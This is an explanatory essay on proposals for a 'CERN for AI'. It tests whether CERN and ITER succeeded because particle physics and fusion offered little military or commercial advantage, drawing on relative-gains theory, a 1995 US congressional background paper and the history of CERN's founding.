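# Do physics collaborations cooperate because little military or commercial advantage is at stake?

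## What is claimed about CERN, ITER and a joint AI lab?

People who want several countries to build or study advanced AI together often cite the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER as evidence that governments with competing interests can run a very expensive laboratory together. One objection is that countries shared particle physics and fusion research because neither was likely to lead to weapons or commercial products soon, whereas advanced AI is likely to lead to both. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on why governments joined CERN and ITER, and partly on what they expect to gain from being ahead in AI.

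### The two projects

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. Its physicists study the smallest constituents of matter by smashing particles together, chiefly in the Large Hadron Collider. European governments created it by treaty in 1954. Member states pay in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Each sends two delegates to the council, one representing its government and one its scientists. Chatham House, a London policy institute, counted 23 members in its essay on the subject, 22 of them European and the other Israel. Estonia and Slovenia have joined since.

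The United States, Russia and China, the three powers whose rivalry matters most for AI, have never had a vote at CERN. The United States is an observer, not a member. It pays nothing into the regular budget, though it has contributed to particular projects, and about 2,000 of the 17,000 people who work at CERN come from there, the largest national group, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Scientists release plans for an even bigger atom smasher*. Russia was also an observer until the council suspended its status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China has never been a member.

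ITER, originally the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and ITER is an experiment to show that people can control the reaction on the scale of a power station. It will not sell electricity. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute largely in kind, with each member's own industry building magnets or sections of the reactor vessel and shipping them to the site. Because the United States and China are rivals and both full members, ITER is a closer precedent than CERN for any AI project that would include them both.

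### What counts as a stake

A military stake is the advantage in war or deterrence that a country expects from having a technology before its rivals. A commercial stake is the profit or industrial lead that a country or firm expects from having a technology before its competitors. The stake can therefore be small for an extremely useful technology if everyone will have it at about the same time, and large for a speculative one if governments believe that the leader will keep its lead.

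"Near-term" means within roughly a decade of the decision to cooperate, soon enough that a government considering membership could plan around the weapon or product. The qualification matters more for fusion than for particle physics because a working fusion industry would be worth a great deal. The claim about ITER can therefore only be that the market looked too distant to compete over.

Governments also join scientific projects for prestige or to bring former enemies together. These motives can be strong, but they are diplomatic. The objection concerns only direct stakes, meaning the military or commercial advantages that come from a project's own results.

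Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the term for the models that took the most computation to train and that may threaten national security.

### Several proposals under one name

According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the phrase "CERN for AI" has been in public use since 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested the idea at a summit in Geneva. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. They differ considerably in what members would share, and the objection about stakes applies more strongly to some than to others.

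Some want a public counterweight to the large AI companies. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories founded in 2018, campaigns for a publicly funded central hub with a network of research clusters around it. Its founding members began promoting the idea in 2017, according to Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects*. ICAIN, a network launched by Switzerland, already pools computing power, data and talent. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists ICAIN's fields as climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid. Hardly any government would expect sharing that kind of work to put it at a serious military or commercial disadvantage.

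A second group of proposals concerns safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketches an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and CERN, with its own computing power and engineers and with access to companies' models by agreement. Commercial interests could still impede such a project, even though everyone would like everyone else to have methods for making models reliable. Chatham House points out that such a body would depend on companies for its knowledge of the strongest systems, that the companies want to keep their data and designs secret, and that good testing might require a copy of the model.

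In the European Union the label often refers to computing capacity. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN when she announced a large public investment in AI, but she noted a difference: "For AI, we need the private sector to be fully involved in our gigafactories." (MediaPost's *EU Commission Launches InvestAI Initiative, Urges Open-Source Approach* carried the speech.) European states would pool money because an industrial lead is at stake and they are behind. This suggests, contrary to the objection, that high stakes can lead countries to cooperate when they share a competitor.

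The remaining proposals would have countries build frontier models jointly. The Future of Life Institute, in *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), described a cooperative megaproject that would concentrate the training of frontier models in one facility. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a single civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies, possibly across several sites. The idea also has sympathisers in the industry. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause in building larger models and said he thought so. He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as human-level AI came close (quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

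The objection is strongest for a joint AI lab, because a lab that trains the strongest models in the world produces what its members might otherwise race to own. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers such a project as one way to exit a future agreement restricting AI, describes the coordination it would need as perhaps unprecedented. It adds that a successful project could itself become powerful compared with any single member state, a concern that particle colliders have not raised.

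### The American pattern in 1995

A version of the claim is much older than the AI debate. The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on technical questions. Its background paper *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995) reviewed American experience with joint projects in particle physics, fusion and space. In a short passage on technology transfer, it reports that American policymakers had tried to safeguard fields in which the country held a clear lead or a significant commercial advantage, such as space technology. They had been more open in fields where the United States was less dominant or the industrial return was less certain, such as fusion research and "some areas of high-energy physics" (particle physics at large accelerators).

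The passage is the plainest statement of the idea in the AI debate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses an "or" to join two different conditions, whether a country leads a field and whether the field is commercially valuable. A country that trails has a reason to be open whatever the field is worth, because it will learn more than it gives away. American openness in fusion could therefore reflect the strength of the European, Japanese and Russian programmes as much as fusion's distance from the market. Either condition would predict a guarded United States in frontier AI, where American companies lead and the commercial return is obvious.

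The paper is also about one country, and mostly about one kind of stake. The Office of Technology Assessment left defence research out of its scope, so the finding is weak evidence about military advantage. A footnote even suggests that countries can cooperate when military advantage is at stake, since it describes cooperation with allies in supplying and producing defence technology as an important part of US security policy for the previous four decades.

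Two examples elsewhere in the paper, both from the semiconductor industry, show that commercial stakes do not always keep collaboration within national borders. The US government spent nearly $800 million over eight years on SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip producers and suppliers, to secure a national base in microelectronics for commerce and defence. In the same period, the American company IBM, the Japanese company Toshiba and the German company Siemens were jointly developing the next generation of memory chips for profit, at a cost of billions.

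The United States also cooperated in space, the field it guarded, and was then building a space station with Europe, Japan, Canada and Russia. NASA kept control of the main decisions about the station, while the ITER partners had a roughly equal voice in the design of the reactor.

The office also reported that "some" thought collaboration was especially important for expensive research that would not be commercially viable in the short or medium term. Advocates were already using that argument for both ITER and the space station in the 1990s. This is some evidence that governments cared about how far off commercial use was, though advocates will say what they think governments want to hear.

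The office also thought CERN's rules unrealistic for the United States, because members contribute in proportion to national income but have equal votes, so it would pay far more than its say in decisions justified. That would keep a very large country out of a CERN-like body even if no military or commercial advantage were at stake.

### Who makes the argument about AI

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, makes the most direct statement in a 2024 paper. He accepts the half of the analogy that concerns cost, because accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small European countries, so governments pooled their money, and the computing clusters that train frontier models are on a similar path. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, also bases the comparison with CERN, ITER and the space station on high fixed costs.

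He then identifies "a serious disanalogy". The three projects are mainly scientific and lack significant dual-use (both civilian and military) implications. Frontier AI, Belfield argues, is far more dual-use and arguably a vital strategic asset, so cooperation between adversaries would be much more fraught, and the risk that spies would steal the models is very high. He concludes that a joint US-China project is "neither feasible nor desirable".

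As a remedy, he proposes changing the partners to the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied governments paid different amounts for different degrees of access. But he ranks this allied project as less feasible than either a purely private or a purely national one.

Belfield describes CERN and ITER but gives no history of why governments agreed to them, which the objection needs. The physicist John Ellis provides part of that history in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), where he writes that CERN's insistence on avoiding any association with military research played a key role in making it a global centre. Ellis is an insider who admires the rule, and CERN's membership and user base may have grown for other reasons. CAIRNE, for instance, credits CERN's treaty basis, independence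 from industry and purely public funding, in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

No single one of these authors defends the whole argument. Put together from their pieces, it runs as follows.

1. The results of CERN and ITER promised their members no near-term weapon or product.
2. Governments agreed to share the projects because of that.
3. Frontier AI promises both weapons and products to whoever is ahead.
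4. The success of CERN and ITER therefore gives little reason to expect that governments would share a lab that builds frontier AI.

Belfield supplies the military half of step 1 and most of step 3. Ellis and the 1995 paper partly support step 2, which is the weakest step and the one the argument depends on.

### Three ways to read "because"

If low stakes are necessary for cooperation, governments do not share projects with high direct stakes, and no design could make a joint frontier AI lab work. One clear case of sharing under high stakes would refute this, and allied weapons production looks like such a case. That leaves only the narrower claim that low stakes are necessary for cooperation between adversaries, which is consistent with Belfield's choice of partners.

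Alternatively, low stakes might be sufficient for cooperation, meaning that countries will work together whenever a project offers little military or commercial advantage. Few people would say so outright, but the hope that a lab confined to safety research would find members easily because it threatens nobody is based on something like this claim. Evidence against it would include harmless projects that failed for lack of partners, or signs that CERN's members needed another reason to cooperate, such as costs that no European country could bear alone.

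The most modest reading is that low stakes make cooperation easier but are not required for it. As the stakes rise, governments would admit fewer partners, keep more control and share less of what they know, but they would not necessarily walk away. A joint AI lab would then be possible, with tighter limits on who could join and what members could see. This reading is hard to test because no single case can refute it. The useful evidence would come from comparing how the same governments, in the same years, handled technologies with different military or commercial potential.

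## Why would low stakes make cooperation easier?

A government that shares a technology gives up the chance to have it to itself, and it risks its partner gaining more, its secrets leaking and its firms losing business. Each of these losses is usually smaller when little military or commercial advantage is at stake, though for different reasons. Some of the reasons have less to do with the size of the advantage than with how the government that gains it could use it.

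Jervis (1978) analysed cooperation between states using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each has a reason to cheat whatever the other does. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little if a partner exploits them and gain little by exploiting a partner. Low stakes reduce both the loss and the gain. Jervis also thought cooperation more likely when states gain a lot by working together and lose a lot by failing to. Low stakes don't help with this, because a laboratory whose results nobody can misuse may also be one that nobody needs much.

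### Fear that the partner will gain more

The political scientist Joseph Grieco explained why a state might refuse a deal that would benefit it in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco defends realism, the school of thought which holds that states must look after their own security because no authority above them enforces promises. A partner that gains more today may be a stronger opponent tomorrow. States therefore care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with what their partner gains, as well as about what they gain in total. Grieco expressed this in a formula:

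U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is how much the state values the deal after accounting for that gap. Presumably the state joins if U is above zero and stays out if U is below zero.

Suppose a joint laboratory would be worth 10 to one country and 14 to its partner. In deciding whether to join, the first country subtracts k times the gap of 4 from its own gain. If k is 0.5, the result is 8 and it joins. If k is 3, the result is −2 and it stays out, although the laboratory would have left it better off. It is indifferent when k is 2.5, its own gain divided by the gap.

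If both gains were ten times larger, the countries would gain 100 and 140. The gap would be 40, and the break-even value of k would still be 2.5. A country with k at 3 would score −20 instead of −2, so it would object more strongly but make the same decision. On this account, higher stakes can stop a deal only if they widen the gap relative to the gains or make the country more sensitive to it.

Compensation can also remove the problem. If the partner hands over 2, both countries gain 12, the gap disappears and the first country joins whatever its k. A smaller payment can be enough. With k at 3, each unit transferred adds 7 to the first country's score, 1 directly and 6 because the gap shrinks by two units, so a payment of 0.3 raises its score from −2 to just above zero. The partner still does very well. If both countries have the same k, their scores always add up to their combined gains,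 here 24, so there is always some division that both would accept. Concern about relative gains can therefore prevent a profitable deal only if compensation is hard to arrange or hard to trust.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula allows cooperation in some cases where Grieco said a state would decline because its partners gain more. In his example, a state expects 25 from an arrangement and its partner expects 60. With k at 0.7, the state scores 0.5 and joins, though its partner gets more than twice as much.

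His main criticism was that Grieco had ignored the status quo. The formula compares a deal with zero, as if staying out would change nothing. But a state may accept an alliance from which its ally gains far more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the example above, a country that scores −2 inside the laboratory should still join if it expects −5 outside. High stakes can therefore encourage cooperation as well as discourage it, depending on what states think will happen without an agreement. Conversely, a state that is comfortable as it is may refuse a deal even if it would gain more than its partner.

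### When a gap in gains matters

Grieco thought that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, was always above zero, even between allies. Robert Powell asked when states would behave as if they cared about the gap. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he built a simple game in which states want only to do as well as they can over time. An advantage gained in one round matters if the winner can use it to attack in the next. Cooperation breaks down when the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make it a real option. If those losses are too high, the gap no longer matters, and the same states, with the same preferences, can cooperate again.

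On this view, k reflects the situation rather than a government's temperament. A partner that learns more about subatomic particles gains little it could use to threaten anyone, however much the knowledge cost, while a partner that learns to guide missiles more accurately can use that knowledge directly. Low military stakes ease cooperation because the gains are hard to turn against the other side, which keeps k low.

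Some gains make cooperation harder still because they accumulate. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied negotiations over things that strengthen whoever gets them, such as territory that improves a state's military position. Compensation is less reliable in these cases, because a country that accepts a smaller share now in return for later payments depends on a partner that may become strong enough to stop paying. In the laboratory example, a transfer of 2 solves the problem only if it arrives before the partner's advantage does, or if the weaker country has some other way to make the partner pay. Money also does little to offset a lead in weapons unless the country that receives it can buy equivalent protection.

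Commercial stakes have a less predictable effect than military ones on k, a government's sensitivity to its partner gaining more. The gap in gains harms a country directly if its partner's firms take customers from its own firms, but it may do almost no harm if they sell into new markets. Even then, a government may worry if the partner is a military rival, since a richer rival can afford more weapons.

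In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less once there are more than two. The laboratory example can show why if we add a third country, similar to the other two, that stays outside the project and gains nothing. The first country still falls 4 behind its partner, but it moves 10 ahead of the outsider. If it worries about both equally, the project improves its relative position on average, and a higher k now makes it more willing to join. This effect grows with the number of outsiders.

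This depends, however, on how much the first country worries about its partner relative to other countries. In this example, the partner's lead counts against the deal once the partner accounts for more than five-sevenths of the first country's worry. Two dominant rivals that worry mainly about each other are therefore close to the two-state case, however many small countries surround them. Snidal accepted that relative gains could still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate the system.

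### Secrecy

Members of a joint laboratory have to share technical information across borders. Engineers need each other's drawings, visiting staff handle each other's data, and scientists expect to publish. When the work has military uses, governments restrict all of this through classification and export controls, the laws that limit sending sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad. American law even treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. These restrictions cause delays. They also reduce what a member gets for its money, because a country that may not look inside a component cannot learn how to build one and has to trust that it is well made.

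Countries usually risk little by cooperating on research that has little military or commercial value. The Office of Technology Assessment observed in its 1995 paper that rapid exchange of information had made the results of almost all scientific research international, even when the projects were essentially national. A country that will publish its results anyway gives up little by letting foreigners help to produce them.

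The office also expected technological leaks to become harder to prevent as knowledge spread faster. That weakens the case for keeping partners out, since a secret is worth less if it will soon leak. The office still thought the United States might sometimes need to control leading-edge technologies closely within a collaboration, which is a reason to restrict what partners see but not necessarily to refuse them.

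### Quarrels over patents, contracts and sites

Members have more to fight over when the work has commercial value. The Office of Technology Assessment expected costs and benefits to be especially hard to divide when technologies promised high industrial returns. It named technology transfer and site selection as likely sources of contention in almost all future negotiations. One study it cited found that the host country receives between 40 and 70 percent of the money spent operating a large international facility. Much of that pays for construction, materials and services, so hosting may do less for a country's advanced industries than its politicians hope.

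Usually only one country can host a project, and only one can own an exclusive patent. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post about theories of international relations, argues that dividing a good is always a relative matter, however a state generally feels about its partner's success. A share that goes to one claimant cannot go to another, but all members can have the same scientific result at once. When a project produces less that members must divide, they have less to settle before they can start.

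A common remedy is fair return, a rule that gives each member's industry contracts in proportion to what the member pays in. The rule reassures governments, but the best or cheapest supplier does not always get the work. The European Space Agency has used a strict version, while CERN has used a looser one to keep prices close to the lowest bid.

Long-lasting benefits make bargaining slower. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon argues that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time will find an agreement easier to enforce, but will also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose two members would each receive 5 a year, and one could raise its share to 6 by delaying the start for a year. If the benefits end after three years, it would get 15 by signing now and 12 by holding out. If they end after twenty years, it would get 100 by signing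 now and 114 by holding out. Holding out gives it more whenever the benefits last longer than six years. Multiplying the yearly benefits by ten would not change this, so their size is again not the cause. Profitable patents and industrial leads slow bargaining because their benefits last.

The size of the stakes has some effect because negotiating takes time. Lawyers and ministers take roughly as long to argue over a small royalty as over a large one, and governments will not spend months on terms that hardly affect them. A low-stakes project can therefore start with vague patent rules that would be unacceptable if anyone expected the patents to earn much.

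### Companies that would rather not share

Firms have clearer interests than governments, and those interests are often better organised. A company that sells a product, or expects to soon, can estimate what it would lose if its government shared the underlying technology with a foreign competitor, so it has good reason to lobby against sharing. If the product is decades away, no company has a business to protect, and firms see a joint project mainly as a customer. Contractors usually want a project to continue, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that some expensive projects had built up strong industrial constituencies.

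When a project is close to commercial use, firms can also reasonably argue that governments should not pay for what companies could do themselves. The Reagan administration took this view in 1981 when it sought to end funding for a demonstration plant, planned with West Germany and Japan, to turn coal into liquid fuel. Falling oil prices also weakened the case for the plant, and the office's account does not attribute the decision to lobbying. This example therefore shows that a project close to commercial use can lose government support, but not that companies caused the loss.

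### The temptation to go it alone

Some governments would rather own a large facility than share it. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted an observer who called very large facilities "symbols of power" that countries share only when they have no alternative. The office thought this somewhat overstated, but it described American practice in similar terms. It found that the United States had historically collaborated only when doing so left domestic science unaffected or when it could keep the lead.

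A government deciding whether to share a laboratory weighs the value of sole possession against the extra cost. Suppose a laboratory would cost 10 to build nationally and 12 to build jointly, with the extra 2 going to coordination. Five equal members would each pay 2.4, saving 7.6. A country will build alone only if it can afford the 10 and values sole possession at more than 7.6. Low stakes make that unlikely, because sole possession of something with no military or commercial use is not worth much.

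A high price also makes a country unlikely to build alone. If the laboratory costs ten times as much, whether built alone or shared, sharing saves 76 instead of 7.6. A country that values sole possession at 50 would build the cheap laboratory alone and share the expensive one, even though its military and commercial stakes are the same in both cases.

Prestige also makes sole possession valuable, so countries can be tempted to keep even harmless projects to themselves. The two Gemini telescopes threatened nobody, but American astronomers at first wanted them to be purely national. The government looked for foreign partners only after Congress refused to pay for more than half of the project.

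### Cost sharing as a rival explanation

A project with little at stake is hard to fund and easy to cut because neither the military nor industry will argue that it needs the project. Governments that still want it have a reason to look for partners to share the cost, whether or not they feel safe with them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, government agencies and science officials consistently cited saving money as a principal motive for sharing large science projects. It added that European countries collaborated so much largely because they had little choice.

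Foreign partners can also protect a project from cancellation by its own government. Some American scientists told the office that they wanted multi-year funding because they had to justify their projects again every year, and many believed that Congress would hesitate to cancel something it had promised to foreign allies. The office found no major project that had gone international for this reason alone. Still, foreign commitments may partly replace the domestic support that a project with military or commercial value would have.

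The wish to share costs explains cooperation on expensive, harmless projects just as well as their harmlessness does. We can't tell from CERN and ITER which explanation is right, because both are expensive and both are usually described as having been harmless when governments agreed to them. The two explanations lead to different predictions about cheap, harmless research. Governments should share it readily if fear is the main obstacle, but may not bother if cost is the main motive. The predictions also differ for expensive technology with high direct stakes, such as the AI a joint frontier lab would build. If cost is the main motive, governments should share that too once it is expensive enough.

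The case for cost sharing also has a weakness. The office knew of no study that had measured how much individual countries saved by collaborating, and it warned that they might save less than they expected because they still had to fund research at home to benefit from the joint work. Governments can collaborate because they expect savings, even if they never get them, so a project's high cost is better evidence that they wanted partners than that collaborating saved them money.

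### Three predictions

If low stakes make cooperation easier, the same partners should take longer to agree, share less and leave more often when they work on a technology with military or commercial value than when they work on basic science. A comparison of the same governments in the same years is fair only if the projects also cost about the same, because otherwise the effect of cost could be mistaken for the effect of stakes. If governments shared weapons or profitable technologies as readily and as fully as they shared physics, that would count against the prediction.

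If low stakes make cooperation easier, collaborations should also become more guarded as commercial use approaches. Those that began with open publication should move towards restricted data and disputed patents, and their members should put more into their own programmes. The cost of a large machine does not usually fall at this stage, so if members become more guarded while the cost stays high, the need to share costs cannot explain the change. However, private investors may arrive at the same time, which would reduce the need for partners even if governments trusted each other as much as before.

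Finally, high-stakes projects should survive only if they have few members, partitions or side payments. A small group can check whether everyone is keeping their promises, and it has fewer places from which a secret can leak. This is compatible with Snidal's result, because the other rivals whose presence reduces the worry about relative gains can be outside the project. A few allies facing a stronger outsider are therefore in a good position to cooperate, while two dominant rivals with no one else to worry about are in the worst position.

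In a partitioned project, each partner owns and controls its own part and shares only the connections between parts. This keeps knowledge from passing between partners and, if no money changes hands, leaves them less to quarrel about. It works only if the technology can be divided into separate parts. Space hardware often can be, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the systems of a fusion reactor were too closely linked for decentralised work. Side payments, which include guaranteed contracts as well as cash, work best when the gains are commercial and members can measure them.

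This last prediction could hold by chance, since plenty of harmless projects also have few members or let each country build its own part. Finding these features in high-stakes projects gives the prediction some support only if they are more common, or more restrictive, there than elsewhere. The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a large, open and fully integrated project in which military rivals shared a technology that each could have used against the other.

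## Was particle physics free of military and commercial stakes, and was that enough?

CERN's founders looked for a branch of physics that governments would not want to keep to themselves. The laboratory is large, open and run jointly by its members, but because of that choice it is not strong evidence that stakes matter little. Security still played a part, since it gave the United States reasons to support the laboratory. Low stakes have also not always been enough, as some equally harmless projects in particle physics have failed to find enough partners.

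### How governments founded CERN

In the late 1940s European physicists could not afford the particle accelerators that Americans were building. One of CERN's founders recalled in CERN Courier that the American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had advised that European countries would have to pool their resources. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), Kowarski, a nuclear physicist who had helped to plan the laboratory, likewise recalled that around 1950 no European country seemed willing to pay alone for a place at the front of the field.

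The first official proposal came in December 1949 at a European Cultural Conference in Lausanne, where Raoul Dautry, head of the French atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. It called for a joint research institution with equipment that no single member could afford. In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, proposed a resolution at UNESCO's general conference in Florence authorising UNESCO to help create regional laboratories. Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, then recruited a board of European physicists. He chose them as individuals instead of asking governments to appoint delegates, so experts had agreed on most of the aims and means before any government had to commit itself.

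Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in Geneva in February 1952. Kowarski thought they ratified it quickly, in under three months, because it cost so little. The planners expected to need at most $250,000, while their first estimate for seven years of the permanent laboratory was $27.3 million. Members could also use all the plans and drawings freely. Twelve states signed the permanent convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*.

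Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It also requires that results be "published or otherwise made generally available". The publication rule matters as much as the military one, because no country can get ahead of its rivals with results that everybody reads at the same time. The founders therefore kept the stakes low through these rules as well as their choice of subject.

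### Why CERN has no reactor

CERN's founders could have chosen a subject with more practical use. Krige (2004) points out in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that in the late 1940s high-energy physics was not yet distinct from nuclear research, and that the word "physics" made people think of reactors, bombs and state secrets. Many Europeans first took Rabi's resolution to mean a laboratory with both an accelerator and a nuclear reactor. Brookhaven, the American laboratory Rabi held up as a model, was getting both.

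According to Kowarski, governments were ready to spend money on atomic energy, but it also made them secretive and inclined to work alone. The planners therefore wanted a field that avoided the "taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough for its successes to help national nuclear programmes. By June 1950 the leading figures had recognised high-energy physics as the obvious candidate. A meeting in Geneva that December chose an accelerator over a reactor (Petitjean 2006, *Cool heads in the cold war*).

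Krige, one of the historians who wrote the official *History of CERN*, reports that Rabi gave much the same explanation many times. Rabi believed that a reactor would have undermined any joint European effort, because each government would have put its national interest first and protected its own nuclear relationship with Washington. Brookhaven was a model only of how rival institutions could run expensive equipment together. Another historian of the laboratory concludes in *CERN* (Shells and Pebbles, 2025) that CERN's creators knew they had to keep military and industrial interests out if governments were to pay.

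CERN's founders chose accelerators partly because reactors had military and commercial value. Kowarski and Rabi were recalling their own decisions, and CERN's *Early beginnings* credits Kowarski with originally proposing a laboratory with an accelerator and no military purpose. Both men had reason to present the choice as wise. But their accounts agree, and the need to share costs does not explain the choice of accelerators, since reactors were expensive too.

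Another reason concerned West Germany. An Allied law of 1946 prohibited German work on applied nuclear physics and reactor construction. Krige suggests in *Isidor I. Rabi and CERN* (2005) that Rabi avoided supporting a reactor mainly because he wanted West Germany to take part. The French were promoting a reactor at the time, and Krige later added in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that it would necessarily have kept Germany out.

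The two reasons overlap, because the Allies had imposed the ban for military reasons. But if the obstacle was Germany, a group without it might have managed to share a reactor, whereas no group of European countries could have done so if reactors made every government possessive. By the end of the decade, European countries were supporting two experimental reactors, Halden in Norway and Dragon in Britain, through a joint agency. Reactors were therefore harder to share than accelerators in 1950, but not impossible.

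Kowarski's account also complicates the idea that CERN succeeded because little was at stake. He thought it was easy to win support for nuclear physics because the war had just shown its importance. The founders needed a subject related closely enough to atomic energy that governments would fund it, but not so closely that they would refuse to share it. A subject with no connection to power or weapons might have been even easier to share, but it might not have attracted the money.

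Britain's reluctance to join CERN is harder to explain by military or commercial stakes. According to Petitjean, British physicists thought they were ahead of the rest of Europe in particle physics and found the plan vague. They stayed away from the meetings of 1949 and 1950 and preferred a modest annex to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. One dismissed the project as among UNESCO's "high-flown and crazy ideas". Britain did not sign the provisional agreement, and signed the permanent convention in 1953 after more than a year as an observer. The Office of Technology Assessment found a similar pattern in the United States, which was most open in fields where it did not lead.

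### Why the United States wanted CERN

The American government wanted CERN to exist, though it never joined. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which left the United States with fewer secrets to protect. European physicists took Rabi's resolution as a sign that the Americans would no longer obstruct nuclear research in Europe.

Krige sees the resolution as part of American foreign policy. The State Department wanted to rebuild West Germany as a barrier to communism without reviving German militarism, and an intergovernmental laboratory would let German physics recover while confining it to non-military work. One month before the resolution, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed something similar for coal and steel. American officials also worried about security leaks from the French atomic energy commission, where communist scientists were prominent,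 and a laboratory that held no secrets would avoid that risk.

American weapons research also stood to gain. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months before the Florence meeting, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work, so it suited the United States to have Europeans continue the basic research. Alan Waterman, who directed the National Science Foundation, argued in 1952 that Americans had perfected radar and the atomic bomb by building on foreign discoveries. A 1950 State Department report, which Rabi helped to write, recommended scientific exchange as a discreet way to judge what Soviet and other foreign physicists could do.

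Krige later extended the argument in *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*. Physics Today's 2007 review credits him with establishing that CERN's creators wanted, in part, to make European science "apolitical, liberal, and decidedly Western-leaning". In a letter responding to Krige's article, Herwig Schopper (2005), a former director general of CERN, argued that Rabi had essentially summed up earlier European efforts. Krige answered that he had not meant to assign credit, only to show what Rabi and the State Department wanted. The two positions are compatible, since Europeans had their own reasons for wanting the laboratory and the Americans removed an obstacle.

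These American aims were strategic but not direct stakes, because none required the United States to hold CERN's results before anyone else. Even the benefit to weapons research came from reading what Europeans published. Security interests therefore favoured an open laboratory in this case. They also made cooperation more valuable, which Jervis identified as a separate reason for states to work together. CERN had both low direct stakes and this added incentive, so its success can't show that low stakes would have been enough without the political pressure for a united Western Europe.

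Communists saw the same motives and objected to them. *The Protest that Never Was* (Hof, Ienna and Turchetti) describes an anonymous 1953 pamphlet that accused the United States of trying to take over European science. Geneva's communist party forced a referendum against CERN that year and lost. Anyone who distrusted Washington could see a great deal at stake in the laboratory, though nobody expected its physics to produce a weapon.

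### Do accelerators have weapons uses?

Andre Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni, physicists who worked in Geneva, have argued that accelerator research has weapons uses. One of their concerns is antimatter, which accelerators can produce and which releases a great deal of energy when it meets ordinary matter. In principle, a small quantity could set off a thermonuclear explosion.

The usual reply is that accelerators make far too little antimatter for a bomb. A millionth of a gram of antiprotons contains about 600,000 trillion particles. At ten million a second, which is more than CERN makes now, collecting them would take about 1,900 years, even if physicists could store them all. Accelerators can also produce neutrons, which convert uranium into plutonium, but a reactor is a much easier way to get it. These replies show that CERN's machines are a poor route to a bomb, but they do not rule out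 military uses for some later kind of accelerator.

Pure research can also turn out to have military uses later. The British activist scientist Steven Rose claimed that the purest physics had produced the atomic bomb, and by 1953 governments had seen how quickly a laboratory discovery about uranium became a weapon. But governments have little reason to hold back from cooperating because of a use that nobody foresees.

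A laboratory's staff and visitors may be more useful to armies than its results. The theoretical physicist Murray Gell-Mann advised the American government on bombing strategy in Vietnam while he was a guest researcher at CERN, which caused anger across Western Europe. CERN's convention covers the organisation's own work and cannot stop physicists from using their abilities elsewhere. Hof and colleagues found that CERN's managers actively restrained protest. Staff needed the director general's approval for political activity, and the managers tried to keep campaigns against the war out of public view. They did this partly to protect the laboratory's relations with American and Soviet partners.

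### Products, patents and contracts

CERN's founders expected its results to have little commercial value, and its patent policy reduced the advantage any one member could gain from them. In the copyright notice on Kowarski's 1961 report, CERN claimed no property in patentable inventions described there, offered them for free use, and said it might oppose anyone who tried to patent them. Companies in a member state could profit from an invention, but companies in any other country could use it too.

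Governments could easily agree to share particle physics when nobody expected much profit from it. CERN has since produced at least one invention of enormous commercial importance, the World Wide Web. *U.S. Experience in International Collaboration*, a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, reports that research on particle colliders and related machines has also stimulated magnet technologies with medical and industrial uses. The Web shows that a field can seem commercially worthless when governments agree to share it and turn out to be valuable decades later. It isn't evidence that CERN's members cooperated in spite of commercial stakes, because they could not have planned for it in 1953.

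The commercial benefit that members could predict was the work of building the machines, and they do compete for it. CERN generally buys from the lowest bidder that meets its specifications, but it favours countries that have won fewer contracts than their contributions would justify. A firm from such a country can win a contract by matching the lowest price if its original bid was no more than 20 percent higher.

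This is looser than the European Space Agency's fair-return rule, and it leaves some members with a poor return. Those members may tolerate this because the commercial stakes are low. A government that expected accelerator contracts to build a future industry would probably demand more. The difference between the two rules could also be due to the size of national space industries, which had contracts to defend.

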